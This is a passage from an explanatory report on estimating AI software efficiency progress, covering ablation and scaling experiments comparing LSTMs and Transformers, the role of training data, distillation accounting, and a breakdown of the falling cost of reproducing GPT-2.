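For the same rise in capability and the same growth in compute, using Llama 2's k of 0.20 gives an estimate of 3-fold software improvement a year, while using Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 gives 20-fold.

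Ho, Denain and colleagues ran into this problem when they estimated k from all their models at once. When they left out the dates, their fit attributed some of the software gains to compute, and the yearly factor for the most capable models was only 2.7, compared with 20 when they included the dates. Using models with the same recipe avoids this problem, but they had only twelve such models, all from one company.

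### When bigger training runs also have better methods

In the 2024 formula, software depends only on the date, which implies that every laboratory had equally good methods in a given year. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption is implausible and can make the estimate too high or too low.

If the best-funded laboratories train on the most text and also have the best methods, their models have a low loss for both reasons. But the formula includes only the amount of text, so it attributes the whole reduction in loss to text. This makes the estimate of β too high and the estimated rate of software progress, q ÷ β, too low.

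Estimates from past models overstate software progress if laboratories with better methods use less text or compute because they can compete without more. For example, Llama 3.1 405B used more compute than DeepSeek-V3 but had a less efficient design. Such cases make compute look less useful than it is and software progress look faster than it was.

Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study, and set true progress at 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when better methods tended to go with more text (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they tended to go with less (a correlation of −0.5). The size of the errors depends on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

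There is some evidence about which error is larger. In experiments that keep the methods the same and vary only the amount of text, β is about 0.37. The 2024 fit gave about 0.04. If the experimental figure is right, the growth rate is nine times too high. That does not turn 3-fold a year into a third-fold. The correction applies to the exponent:

e^(ln 3 ÷ 9) = 1.13

Software would then improve only 13% a year, more slowly than chips, which would greatly strengthen the case that hardware is the main source of efficiency gains.

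Whitfill calls the ninefold correction very much a first pass, since the two values of β could differ for many reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had already suggested that the competing values are hard to tell apart in their data because most of their models were small. A rate of 13% is also difficult to reconcile with gpt-oss-20b. At that rate, software progress since GPT-3 would have saved less than half of the compute, while comparing gpt-oss-20b with GPT-4 suggests a saving of at least 67-fold. Later training improves MMLU scores but mostly doesn't improve loss on Wikipedia, so a large correction could still be right for the first stage of training, though applying it to all software progress seems implausible.

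### The teacher's compute

Distillation, in which a new model learns from an older one's output, can make training appear to need far less compute than it did. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. In records of past models, this appears as a saving of more than 30-fold. But training DistilBERT required BERT, and training both took 103% of the compute used for BERT alone.

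Two of Alibaba's Qwen models show how much the estimated saving can depend on whether a teacher model's compute is counted. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released in April 2025, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which was about seven months older. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training took 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the older model and about 7 × 10²³ for the newer one, an 11-fold saving. However, Alibaba trained the newer model partly on the output of larger Qwen3 models, the largest of which took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Adding that run reduces the saving to 1.4-fold. Attributing the whole run to the smaller model is the strictest way to count, because the teacher was also a product and could teach several smaller models.

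Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded the models they knew to be distilled from their main calculation. Including them changed the estimate from 6-fold to 5-fold a year. This check is limited because companies often don't disclose distillation, and many recent models were trained on at least some text generated by other models.

### Training for the test

Developers can also train language models to do well on particular tests, as some did with image generators and GenEval. The higher scores count as software progress in the records even if the models are no better at anything else.

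Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for this by comparing tests that large AI companies had reported results for with tests they had not. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported tests, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With a k of 0.168, though, 0.12 units correspond to a factor of two in compute. An error of that size hardly affects a trend over many years, but it could double an estimate based on two models released a year apart.

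Progress also varies between skills. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores that models typically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six tests, limits fitted to earlier models also described later ones, with an error below 2%. In mathematics, the limit kept rising. A single yearly factor therefore averages over skills in which the same compute yields much higher scores than before and skills in which it yields about the same scores. Some limits may have been stable because the tests left little room for improvement.

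Newer language models take more of the preceding text into account when they predict a word. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that this alone could reduce the loss each year by an amount equal to 10% to 60% of the yearly reduction from all the algorithmic progress they measured. Making longer texts practical to process was itself an achievement in software, but it makes models from different years harder to compare.

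### Missing data on later training

Language models go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict text, and then post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and reason through problems. The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining. Newer estimates use test scores that benefit from both stages, but their compute figures mostly cover pretraining.

If a company uses a great deal of compute to teach a model to reason, and the records omit that compute, the whole improvement looks like better software, which biases the estimated rate of software progress upwards. Leaving out both the compute and the gains from post-training has the opposite effect, because the estimate then misses real savings in compute. Epoch AI lists one estimate that early reasoning models matched the results of models with about 10 times the training compute on some science and mathematics tests. Anthropic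 has put progress in post-training at 3-fold a year, but called this an informal estimate and gave no reasoning.

Reasoning also shifts some computation from training to use. A model that writes thousands of words before each answer may need less training to reach a given score, but each answer takes more computation. None of the yearly factors accounts for this extra computation.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

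The estimates measure two things that are easy to confuse. The first is catching up, which is how quickly others can match an existing capability with less compute. The second is progress at the frontier, which is how much more compute the most capable models would have needed without the latest improvements in software.

Researchers can observe catching up directly if they know the compute, but measuring frontier progress requires a guess about something that never happened. Hernandez and Brown define effective compute by imagining that someone had kept enlarging the models of 2012, with more data and some tuning but no cleverer methods, until they matched those of 2018. Doing this would have been extremely expensive.

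Catching up can be faster because followers know that the goal is achievable, can often read how the leader did it, and can train on the output of the leader's model (distillation). The first model to reach a score may also use more compute than it needs, which makes it easy for the next developer to use less. Distillation helps much less at the frontier, since there is no better model to learn from.

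On the other hand, measuring the compute needed to catch up with a past model omits the advances that first made a capability possible. Hernandez and Brown start counting from AlexNet, so their 44-fold gain excludes AlexNet's own improvement over earlier networks. They suggest that an older game-playing program might have needed at least 1,000 times more compute to reach the level of AlphaGo, which beat a Go champion in 2016, but records of trained models would not include that saving.

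Scher's range of 16-fold to 60-fold is an estimate of catch-up progress. The 6-fold estimate from Ho, Denain and colleagues is closer to a measure of frontier progress, because it is based on the most capable models of each period. When they instead used the models with the most efficient software, regardless of capability, their central estimate rose to 9-fold.

The speed at which the compute needed for a given capability falls matters most to governments that want to control dangerous models by monitoring large groups of chips. *The Closing Window* (2026), a policy paper, cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year and warns that developers may eventually be able to train such models on small clusters that nobody monitors. A 100-fold reduction would take a little over four years at the lowest estimate and less than 14 months at the highest.

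Forecasts of whether AI could speed up its own development depend on how fast software improves with a fixed supply of chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, ran many simulations of AI progress with different assumptions, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of them. That share ranged from 0% in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and Tadepalli found that knowing this rate would remove more of the uncertainty than knowing all the other inputs combined.

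## Experiments that compare old and new methods at equal compute

Researchers abandoned most old methods before modern amounts of compute were available, so records of past models cannot show how well those methods would have worked with that much compute. Testing this requires training old and new designs on the same text with the same number of FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for the main changes to language models between 2012 and 2023, to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold software gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated from the records.

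### Removing one improvement at a time

They first removed improvements one at a time from a small modern Transformer and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss, a procedure called ablation. The model had 3.6 million parameters, about one fifty-thousandth as many as GPT-3. They tried several learning rates for each version and compared the compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

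| Change | What the changed part does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer instead of after | Keeps the numbers inside the network from growing or shrinking too much | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD | Decides how far to adjust each weight | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | Tells the network the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Applies a simple curve to intermediate results | 1.17 |
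| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | A simpler way of normalising | 1.09 |
| Newer learning rate schedules | Change the size of the adjustments during training | Under 1.05 |

These gains do not multiply when the changes are combined. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes together, which produced a Transformer much like the 2017 original. Based on the individual gains, it should have needed 3.55 times as much compute as the modern Transformer, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and updates a running summary of it. The product of the individual gains was 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

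Their explanation is that the parts of a design suit each other. An old part does worse in a modern network than in its original one, so removing improvements one at a time exaggerates what each contributed. The size of the shortfall depends on the method of comparison. Comparing individual training runs, instead of curves fitted to many runs, gives 2.7 for the four Transformer changes and 5.9 for the whole step from the LSTM, both still below the predictions.

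Gundlach and colleagues also took estimates from other papers for improvements that they could not easily test: 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, 3-fold for better training text and 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives a total of 76-fold, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

### A gain that grows with the size of the run

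The missing factor could exist if some improvements save more in large training runs than in small ones. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, on the same collection of web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design, then fitted a curve to the lowest loss that each design reached with a given amount of compute, C:

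LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer of 2017: loss = 1.9 + 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

Modern Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent sets how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It is clearly larger for the Transformers than for the LSTM, so the LSTM falls further behind in bigger runs. Within the experiments, the modern Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. The two Transformers have almost the same exponent, which suggests that the changes made since 2017 save a similar proportion of compute at every size.

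The benefit of one other change, a corrected rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and training text, also depends on scale. Researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan published the original rule in 2020. DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected it in 2022, after finding that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. For a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use give about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens under the old rule, and about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens under the new one. The correction saves almost no compute at 10²⁰ FLOP, but it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 7 at 10²³ FLOP.

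Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a leading model's training compute in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Corrected balance of model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale therefore account for 88% of the total. A 3,360-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.1-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues put the 2024 estimate at 2.8-fold a year, based on a doubling time of 8 months. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained, and they suggest that it could come from better data, better tokenisation, many small inventions or errors in the fitted exponents.

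The same curves imply much slower progress at small compute budgets, with algorithms improving only about 20-fold in a decade at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 a year, or 14 to 58 in a decade, so for small models hardware may have contributed as much as algorithms did.

### How more chips can register as software progress

Gundlach and colleagues treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function, f(C), instead of a single number. If the old method uses C FLOP, the new method reaches the same loss with:

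C ÷ f(C)

An improvement that saves half the compute at every scale has f(C) = 2. For the step from the LSTM to the 2017 Transformer, setting the two fitted curves equal gives roughly:

f(C) = C^0.247 ÷ 1,250

Now suppose a company trains a Transformer with 10²⁰ FLOP and later trains another with 10²² FLOP, using a hundred times as much computation and changing nothing else. The last row is the second row divided by the first.

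| | First run | Second run | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute the Transformer uses (FLOP) | 10²⁰ | 10²² | 100-fold |
| Compute an LSTM would need (FLOP) | 2.8 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 450-fold |
| Gain over the LSTM | 280 | 1,300 | 4.5-fold |

Effective compute, measured against the LSTM, has grown 450-fold. The company's increase in compute accounts for a factor of 100. Anyone using the accounting identity would credit the remaining factor of 4.5 to software, even though nobody improved the software between the two runs. If compute grows about 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models, this effect alone would look like software progress of 59% a year.

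Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives a similar example and calls the result "super confusing". He argues that it explains much of the 2024 estimate, which comes from a formula where software depends only on the date.

Crediting the 4.5 to chips would be just as misleading. Buying more chips to train LSTMs would not have produced it, and neither would inventing the Transformer without training a large one. As with the SAT solvers, part of the gain appears only when both causes are present. Most of the extra compute also came from higher spending, so better chips explain only part of the share due to compute.

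### Two rates for the same models

A yearly rate of software progress therefore depends on which old method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs grows 63% a year, but their gain over ordinary Transformers, in which every token passes through the whole network, is always twofold, so the yearly rate is zero.

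Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. The first measures progress since the methods of 2012. The second is more useful for judging in 2023 whether current methods are still improving, because developers were no longer considering LSTMs. A rate measured against an old baseline can stay high for years without any new inventions, as long as compute keeps growing.

The rate of zero depends on assuming that a mixture of experts saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues took from the literature and did not test. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, and found that the saving grows with compute. Their formula predicts a saving of more than 7-fold at 10²² FLOP for a design that uses about 3% of its experts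 for each token.

To check the prediction, they trained two models on the same trillion tokens: a sparse model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, and an ordinary model with 6.1 billion parameters. The sparse model finished with a slightly lower loss and used about one-seventh as much compute. Including this design would put measured progress over ordinary Transformers above zero and raise Gundlach and colleagues' total for large models.

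### Improvements that do little for small models

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divided improvements into two groups in advance. Compute-independent ones should help at every scale, while compute-dependent ones should help little, or even do harm, until models are large. They tested five improvements by training small versions of GPT-2 for 50,000 steps each, with about 50 million or 110 million parameters:

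| Improvement | Expected type | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

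A gain below 1 means the new method needed more compute than the old one. Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing data between parts of the attention mechanism, and sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Both harmed the smaller model but did almost no harm to the larger one, as Sanderson and colleagues expected.

The three compute-independent improvements fit the theory less well. Their combined gain fell from 3.5 to 1.8 when the model roughly doubled in size, so it did depend on scale, but in the opposite direction. Two model sizes are too few to tell whether it would keep falling. In the larger model, sparse attention also reached a lower loss than layer normalisation (3.42 against 3.50), which is hard to reconcile with its gain of below 1.

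Comparisons at equal FLOP leave out software improvements that speed up training without reducing the arithmetic. FlashAttention, for example, rearranges the attention calculation so that the chip moves less data, which cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. In the accounting identity, this saving raises the FLOP delivered per dollar, not software efficiency. These comparisons also leave out one of the Transformer's main practical advantages over the LSTM. It can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which keeps a GPU busier.

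### Old methods with better settings

These comparisons are fair only if the experimenter tunes the old method as carefully as the new one. For example, developers of several new optimisers (the rules that turn a model's errors into adjustments to its weights) have claimed to train models up to twice as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that many of these claims relied on comparisons with AdamW running on settings copied from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters.

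Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers with equal care on models of four sizes. None of the ten trained models more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the speedup from the best ones fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Tests on small models alone would therefore have overestimated the benefit for large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the same problem could affect their LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate at many sizes and found that two-layer LSTMs did worse than single-layer ones. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might make the LSTM's curve steeper, which would greatly reduce the extrapolated gain.

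### The case that data mattered more

None of these experiments compares training texts. A model's loss depends on which text it has to predict, so loss is a poor way to compare models trained on different texts.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better training text explains most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, while Alibaba used more text for Qwen3, including large amounts of computer-generated mathematics, code and exam questions, to target the skills that people test.

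Millidge compares the two models to a child from the jungle and a child whose parents have prepared it for one exam since birth. The second child gets a much higher mark without being more talented, and may be worse at skills the exam doesn't test. He also points to Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data and each had revenue of around $1 billion.

He admitted that he had no detailed evidence and proposed an experiment that would train an old and a new design on both old and new data, with the same compute. In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han published a larger version of this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public training recipe (the network's design, the optimiser and the training settings) and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a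 fully open model. The collections run from OpenWebText, which contains web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a carefully filtered sample of the web.

Patel and Han trained combinations of these with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, choosing the best model size for each budget. They scored the results on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. The ranges in the table extend one standard deviation either way.

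| Improvement, 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year | Range per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer text | 12.0 | 1.51 | 1.45–1.57 |
| Newer recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 | 1.19–1.29 |
| Both together | About 15 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |

The total for both together is calculated from the yearly figure. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44, so here too the joint gain is much smaller than the separate gains would imply. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores at one compute budget. But they trained only one model for each combination in that test, and the remaining 12% could include the overlap. On a logarithmic scale, the newer text accounts for about 90% of the joint gain if it is counted first, and about 50% if the newer recipe is counted first. Data therefore probably mattered at least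 as much as recipes, but the evidence for the headline ratio of more than three to one is weaker.

At this scale, newer training recipes improved efficiency by 24% a year, more slowly than chips improved. Byrnes independently guessed about 30% a year for changes to the learning algorithm since 2018. Newer training text improved efficiency about as fast as the fastest measured rate for chips. The gains from recipes and from text are both far below the severalfold yearly progress in most estimates based on past models.

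The choice of tests affects these numbers. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, patents and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with simple questions in English. A programming test might have reversed the order. Patel and Han also did not test text written by experts or generated by other models, which is central to Millidge's argument, so they may have missed some of the largest gains from data.

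### Why better data may help large models less

Most of the improvement in public collections came from filtering, and several experiments suggest that filtering helps small models most. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports on more than 500 models trained with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. Choosing web pages that resembled test questions reduced the compute needed for a given score 4.7-fold compared with unfiltered pages, and 2.1-fold compared with DCLM-Baseline, a strong filtered collection. The best filter kept only the top 3% of the text at 10²⁰ FLOP, but it became looser as training compute grew, and the trend implies keeping 30% at 10²³ FLOP.

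Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, went further and found that with enough compute, it is best not to filter the data at all. They took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than on most of the filtered versions, however long they trained it. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best when trained on the unfiltered sample. Some also benefited from extra web pages whose words were in random order, perhaps because a page that mentions both "France" and "Paris" still links the two.

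These models train on the same small sample many times, which favors unfiltered text because a filtered sample runs out of new material sooner. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a collection of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would start to outperform filtered text at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 10,000 times the 10²⁶ FLOP that MIT FutureTech assumed for a modern training run, so filtering should still help today's largest models, though probably less than it helped the models that Patel and Han trained.

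Patel and Han doubt that their result applies to frontier models. They suggest that newer recipes helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, because they prevented failures that never occur in small runs. If so, data would matter less relative to recipes as models grow.

### From 10¹⁷ FLOP to 10²²

Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, which would cost less than $2,000 to rent at the 2017 price. Their largest LSTM run used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, and they got the 3,360-fold gain by extending the curves to runs about 100,000 times as large. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this "heroically extrapolating". Nobody knows whether the LSTM's loss would keep following the same curve at that scale.

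A small error in the exponents also has a large effect at that distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, which includes the 22,000-fold gain they set out to explain. Their result therefore shows that a few scale-dependent changes could account for the historical estimate, but it cannot confirm that estimate.

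Sanderson and colleagues provide a rough check at a larger scale. In the paper that introduced the Transformer, the smaller of two models used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and matched another translation system that used 23 times as much. The larger model used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and matched a system that used 52 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues' curves predict gains over the LSTM of about 90-fold and 175-fold at those two levels of compute. The measured gains are a quarter to a third as large, but they grow with scale at a similar pace. The comparison is loose because the task was translation and at least one of the other systems combined several networks of a different design.

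The experiments also cover only part of the relevant period. Gundlach and colleagues test no innovations from after 2023, and neither they nor Patel and Han include the later training that teaches models to reason. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) predicts that this training also depends strongly on scale, because a model has to solve some problems by itself before it can learn from its successes, but notes that nobody has measured this as cleanly as for pretraining.

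### If compute stops growing

If most of the historical gain came from using a few inventions at ever larger scale, a halt in compute growth would also slow software progress. The fitted curves suggest that at a constant scale of 10¹⁸ FLOP, the changes from 2012 to 2023 would have reduced the compute needed about 170-fold instead of 3,360-fold, or 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.1-fold. Forethought made the same comparison with an earlier version of the estimates and got 155-fold. Most of the 170-fold reduction came from the Transformer, and the other changes reduced the compute needed less than 3-fold in eleven years.

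Forethought gives reasons to expect either less or more progress at constant compute in the future. Past progress of this kind was slower than people had thought, so future progress may be slow too. But if each level of compute makes new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, researchers may have barely begun to explore the ones that suit today's largest runs, and could keep finding them for years without more chips.

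In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) argues that researchers often cannot recognise such algorithms in small experiments, because some of the most valuable ideas look useless or harmful in small models. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could advance, objects that developers can extrapolate from small tests, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few laboratories can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which may be enough to reveal improvements that would not show up in a much smaller test. On this view, a laboratory with a large but fixed supply of chips could keep making discoveries, while one with only a few chips would struggle.

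The answer affects proposals to limit AI by capping training compute. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and restrict research on algorithms, on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year. Forethought argues that if much of that fall came from larger runs, a cap would stay effective for longer than its designers expect, and restricting research would be less necessary. Gains from better data weaken this argument. Patel and Han found a 12-fold gain from newer text with no increase in compute, and developers under a cap would have a strong incentive to look for more such gains.

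## Splitting a fall in cost between hardware and software

Experiments at equal compute don't measure what the compute costs. A developer's bill also falls when chips get cheaper or programs use them more efficiently. GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in February 2019, is a convenient example for dividing such a fall among its causes, because there are estimates of the cost of training a model of its quality in both 2019 and 2026.

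The 2026 figure comes from nanochat, a short public program for training small language models. Its developer is Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later ran Tesla's AI work. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, puts OpenAI's run at 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 an hour each:

32 × 168 × $8 ≈ $43,000

nanochat beat GPT-2 after 3.04 hours on a machine with eight H100s, according to a statement that Willison (2026) quotes. At $24 an hour for the machine, that cost $73, or about 600 times less.

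"Beat" here means a higher score on CORE, which combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. CORE favours nanochat because Karpathy trained it on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to. Both costs cover a single successful training run and exclude the experiments that led to it.

### Four causes of a 600-fold fall

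Steven Byrnes suggests a rough split in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*:

| Cause | Factor | Halvings of the cost | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 2.6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 2.3 | 25% |
| Optimisation for particular hardware | 2.5 | 1.3 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 3.0 | 33% |
| Total | 600 | 9.2 | 100% |

Learning algorithms include the network's design and the optimiser. Nanochat trains most of its weights with Muon, a newer optimiser, instead of AdamW. It also has extra tables of weights that add about 150 million parameters but almost no arithmetic. Optimisation means getting more work out of a given chip, for example with FlashAttention or a tool that combines many small GPU programs into fewer large ones.

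Byrnes leaves two kinds of progress out of the split. One is methods that let models handle long texts, which he considers important but cannot quantify. The other is changes, such as training models to reason at length, that give models new abilities instead of saving compute.

Only the hardware factor comes from published measurements. Byrnes chose the other three as plausible numbers that multiply to the right total, and says he did not check them in detail. Patel and Han's experiments suggest that he may have overestimated the contribution of data and algorithms. His factors for these multiply to 40, but in the experiments their combined gain was about 15-fold. If 15 were right for nanochat, optimisation would have to account for a factor of more than 6. The comparison is rough, however, because Patel and Han used different tests and stopped at 2025.

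### Why the shares use logarithms

Dividing the credit by dollars saved works poorly because the result depends on the order in which the causes are counted. If hardware is counted first, it cuts the cost from $43,000 to about $7,200, which is 83% of the total saving. Better data, counted last, cuts the cost from $573 to $72, which is about 1%. If data is counted first instead, its share is 88%.

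Logarithms avoid this problem by turning multiplication into addition:

share = ln(factor) ÷ ln(total factor)

Hardware's share is ln 6 ÷ ln 600, or 28%. Counting halvings is an equivalent calculation. An eightfold improvement halves the cost three times, whether the cost starts at $43,000 or $573, so data accounts for three of the 9.2 halvings regardless of the order in which the improvements are applied.

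Splitting the fall this way works only if each factor stays the same size whatever else has changed. Better text, for example, would have to cut the cost eightfold with both the old algorithms and the new ones.

### What $8 an hour bought in 2019

Byrnes extrapolates the hardware factor from the general trend in chip prices. Growth of 30% a year for seven years gives 1.3⁷, or 6.3. The speeds and rental prices of the two machines give a more direct check, but the result depends on whether $8 an hour bought one TPU chip or several.

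It bought four. Google's 2019 price list charged $8 an hour for a Cloud TPU v3 device, a board with four chips and an advertised peak of 420 trillion FLOP per second at 16 bits. An H100 reaches 989 trillion at 16 bits and cost Karpathy $3 an hour. Dividing speed by hourly price gives:

TPU v3 device: 420 ÷ 8 = 52.5

H100: 989 ÷ 3 = 330

The H100 therefore delivers 6.3 times as much peak arithmetic per dollar as the TPU v3, which is consistent with Byrnes's figure. Google later gave a slightly higher peak speed for the TPU v3, which would lower the factor to 5.4. If $8 had bought only one chip, the factor would be 25, and hardware would account for half of the fall in cost instead of 28%.

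The price list also casts doubt on Karpathy's description of the machine. If OpenAI used 32 chips, it needed only eight devices, the run cost about $10,750, and the total fall in cost was 147-fold instead of 600-fold. However, press reports in 2019 said that OpenAI used 256 TPU cores. At two cores per chip, that is 128 chips, or 32 devices. Using 32 devices also fits the price of $256 an hour given in 3DTested's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. Karpathy's total of $43,000 is therefore probably right, and "32 chips" should read "32 devices".

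Rental prices reflect the quality of the chips, but they also include electricity, the rest of the machine and the supplier's profit, and they differ between suppliers. At the $1.50 an hour that MIT FutureTech assumed for an H100, the nanochat run would cost $36 and the hardware factor would be 12.6, or 36% of the larger total fall. Applying Epoch AI's more recent growth rate of 49% a year to all seven years would give a hardware factor of 16, but that rate describes chips bought from 2023 to 2025.

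Karpathy had also reproduced GPT-2 in 2024, on the same kind of machine that he used in 2026:

| | OpenAI, 2019 | Karpathy, 2024 | Karpathy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 32 TPU v3 devices | 8 H100s | 8 H100s |
| Hours | 168 | 24 | 3.04 |
| Price per hour | $256 | $28 | $24 |
| Total cost | $43,000 | $672 | $73 |
| FLOP at peak speed | 8.1 × 10²¹ | 6.8 × 10²⁰ | 8.7 × 10¹⁹ |

The last row shows the maximum number of FLOP each machine could have done in the time it took, running at full speed. That maximum fell 94-fold between 2019 and 2026, close to the factor of 100 that Byrnes divides among algorithms, optimisation and data.

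Between 2024 and 2026, the training time fell eightfold on the same type of chip. Karpathy was not yet using CORE in 2024, so the two models may differ somewhat in quality. He also took many of the improvements from another public project, so he was catching up with known methods. Apidog, which makes programming tools, reports that nanochat's training time has since dropped to two hours, or $48 at the same hourly price.

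### Restoring utilisation on a larger cluster

Some improvements are easy to count twice. Byrnes imagines a company whose chips run at 60% of their peak speed. When the company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck and utilisation drops to 40%. Its engineers then rewrite the software and restore it to 60%.

Suppose the company went from 1,000 chips to 2,000:

| Stage | Chips | Utilisation | Useful output, in chips at full speed |
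|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| After the purchase | 2,000 | 40% | 800 |
| After the rewrite | 2,000 | 60% | 1,200 |

Useful output has doubled because compute rose twofold, utilisation fell to two thirds of its earlier level, and software improved 1.5-fold (2 × ⅔ × 1.5 = 2). The company might mistakenly leave out the fall in utilisation and record only the other two factors, which multiply to 3.

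Byrnes would assign the whole doubling to compute, since utilisation was the same at the end as at the start. This gives the correct total but hides the engineers' contribution. Without their work, doubling the number of chips would have increased output by only a third.

Byrnes suspects that this kind of double counting inflates an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei guessed in 2025 that new ideas and more efficient use of hardware together gave about a 4-fold gain each year. Seven years at that rate would give a 16,000-fold gain, far more than the 94-fold gain from everything except hardware in the GPT-2 example. The comparison is not quite fair to Amodei, who thought progress had sped up since 2020 and was describing much larger models, which benefit more from some improvements. Byrnes also has no access to Anthropic's records and admits that he is guessing.

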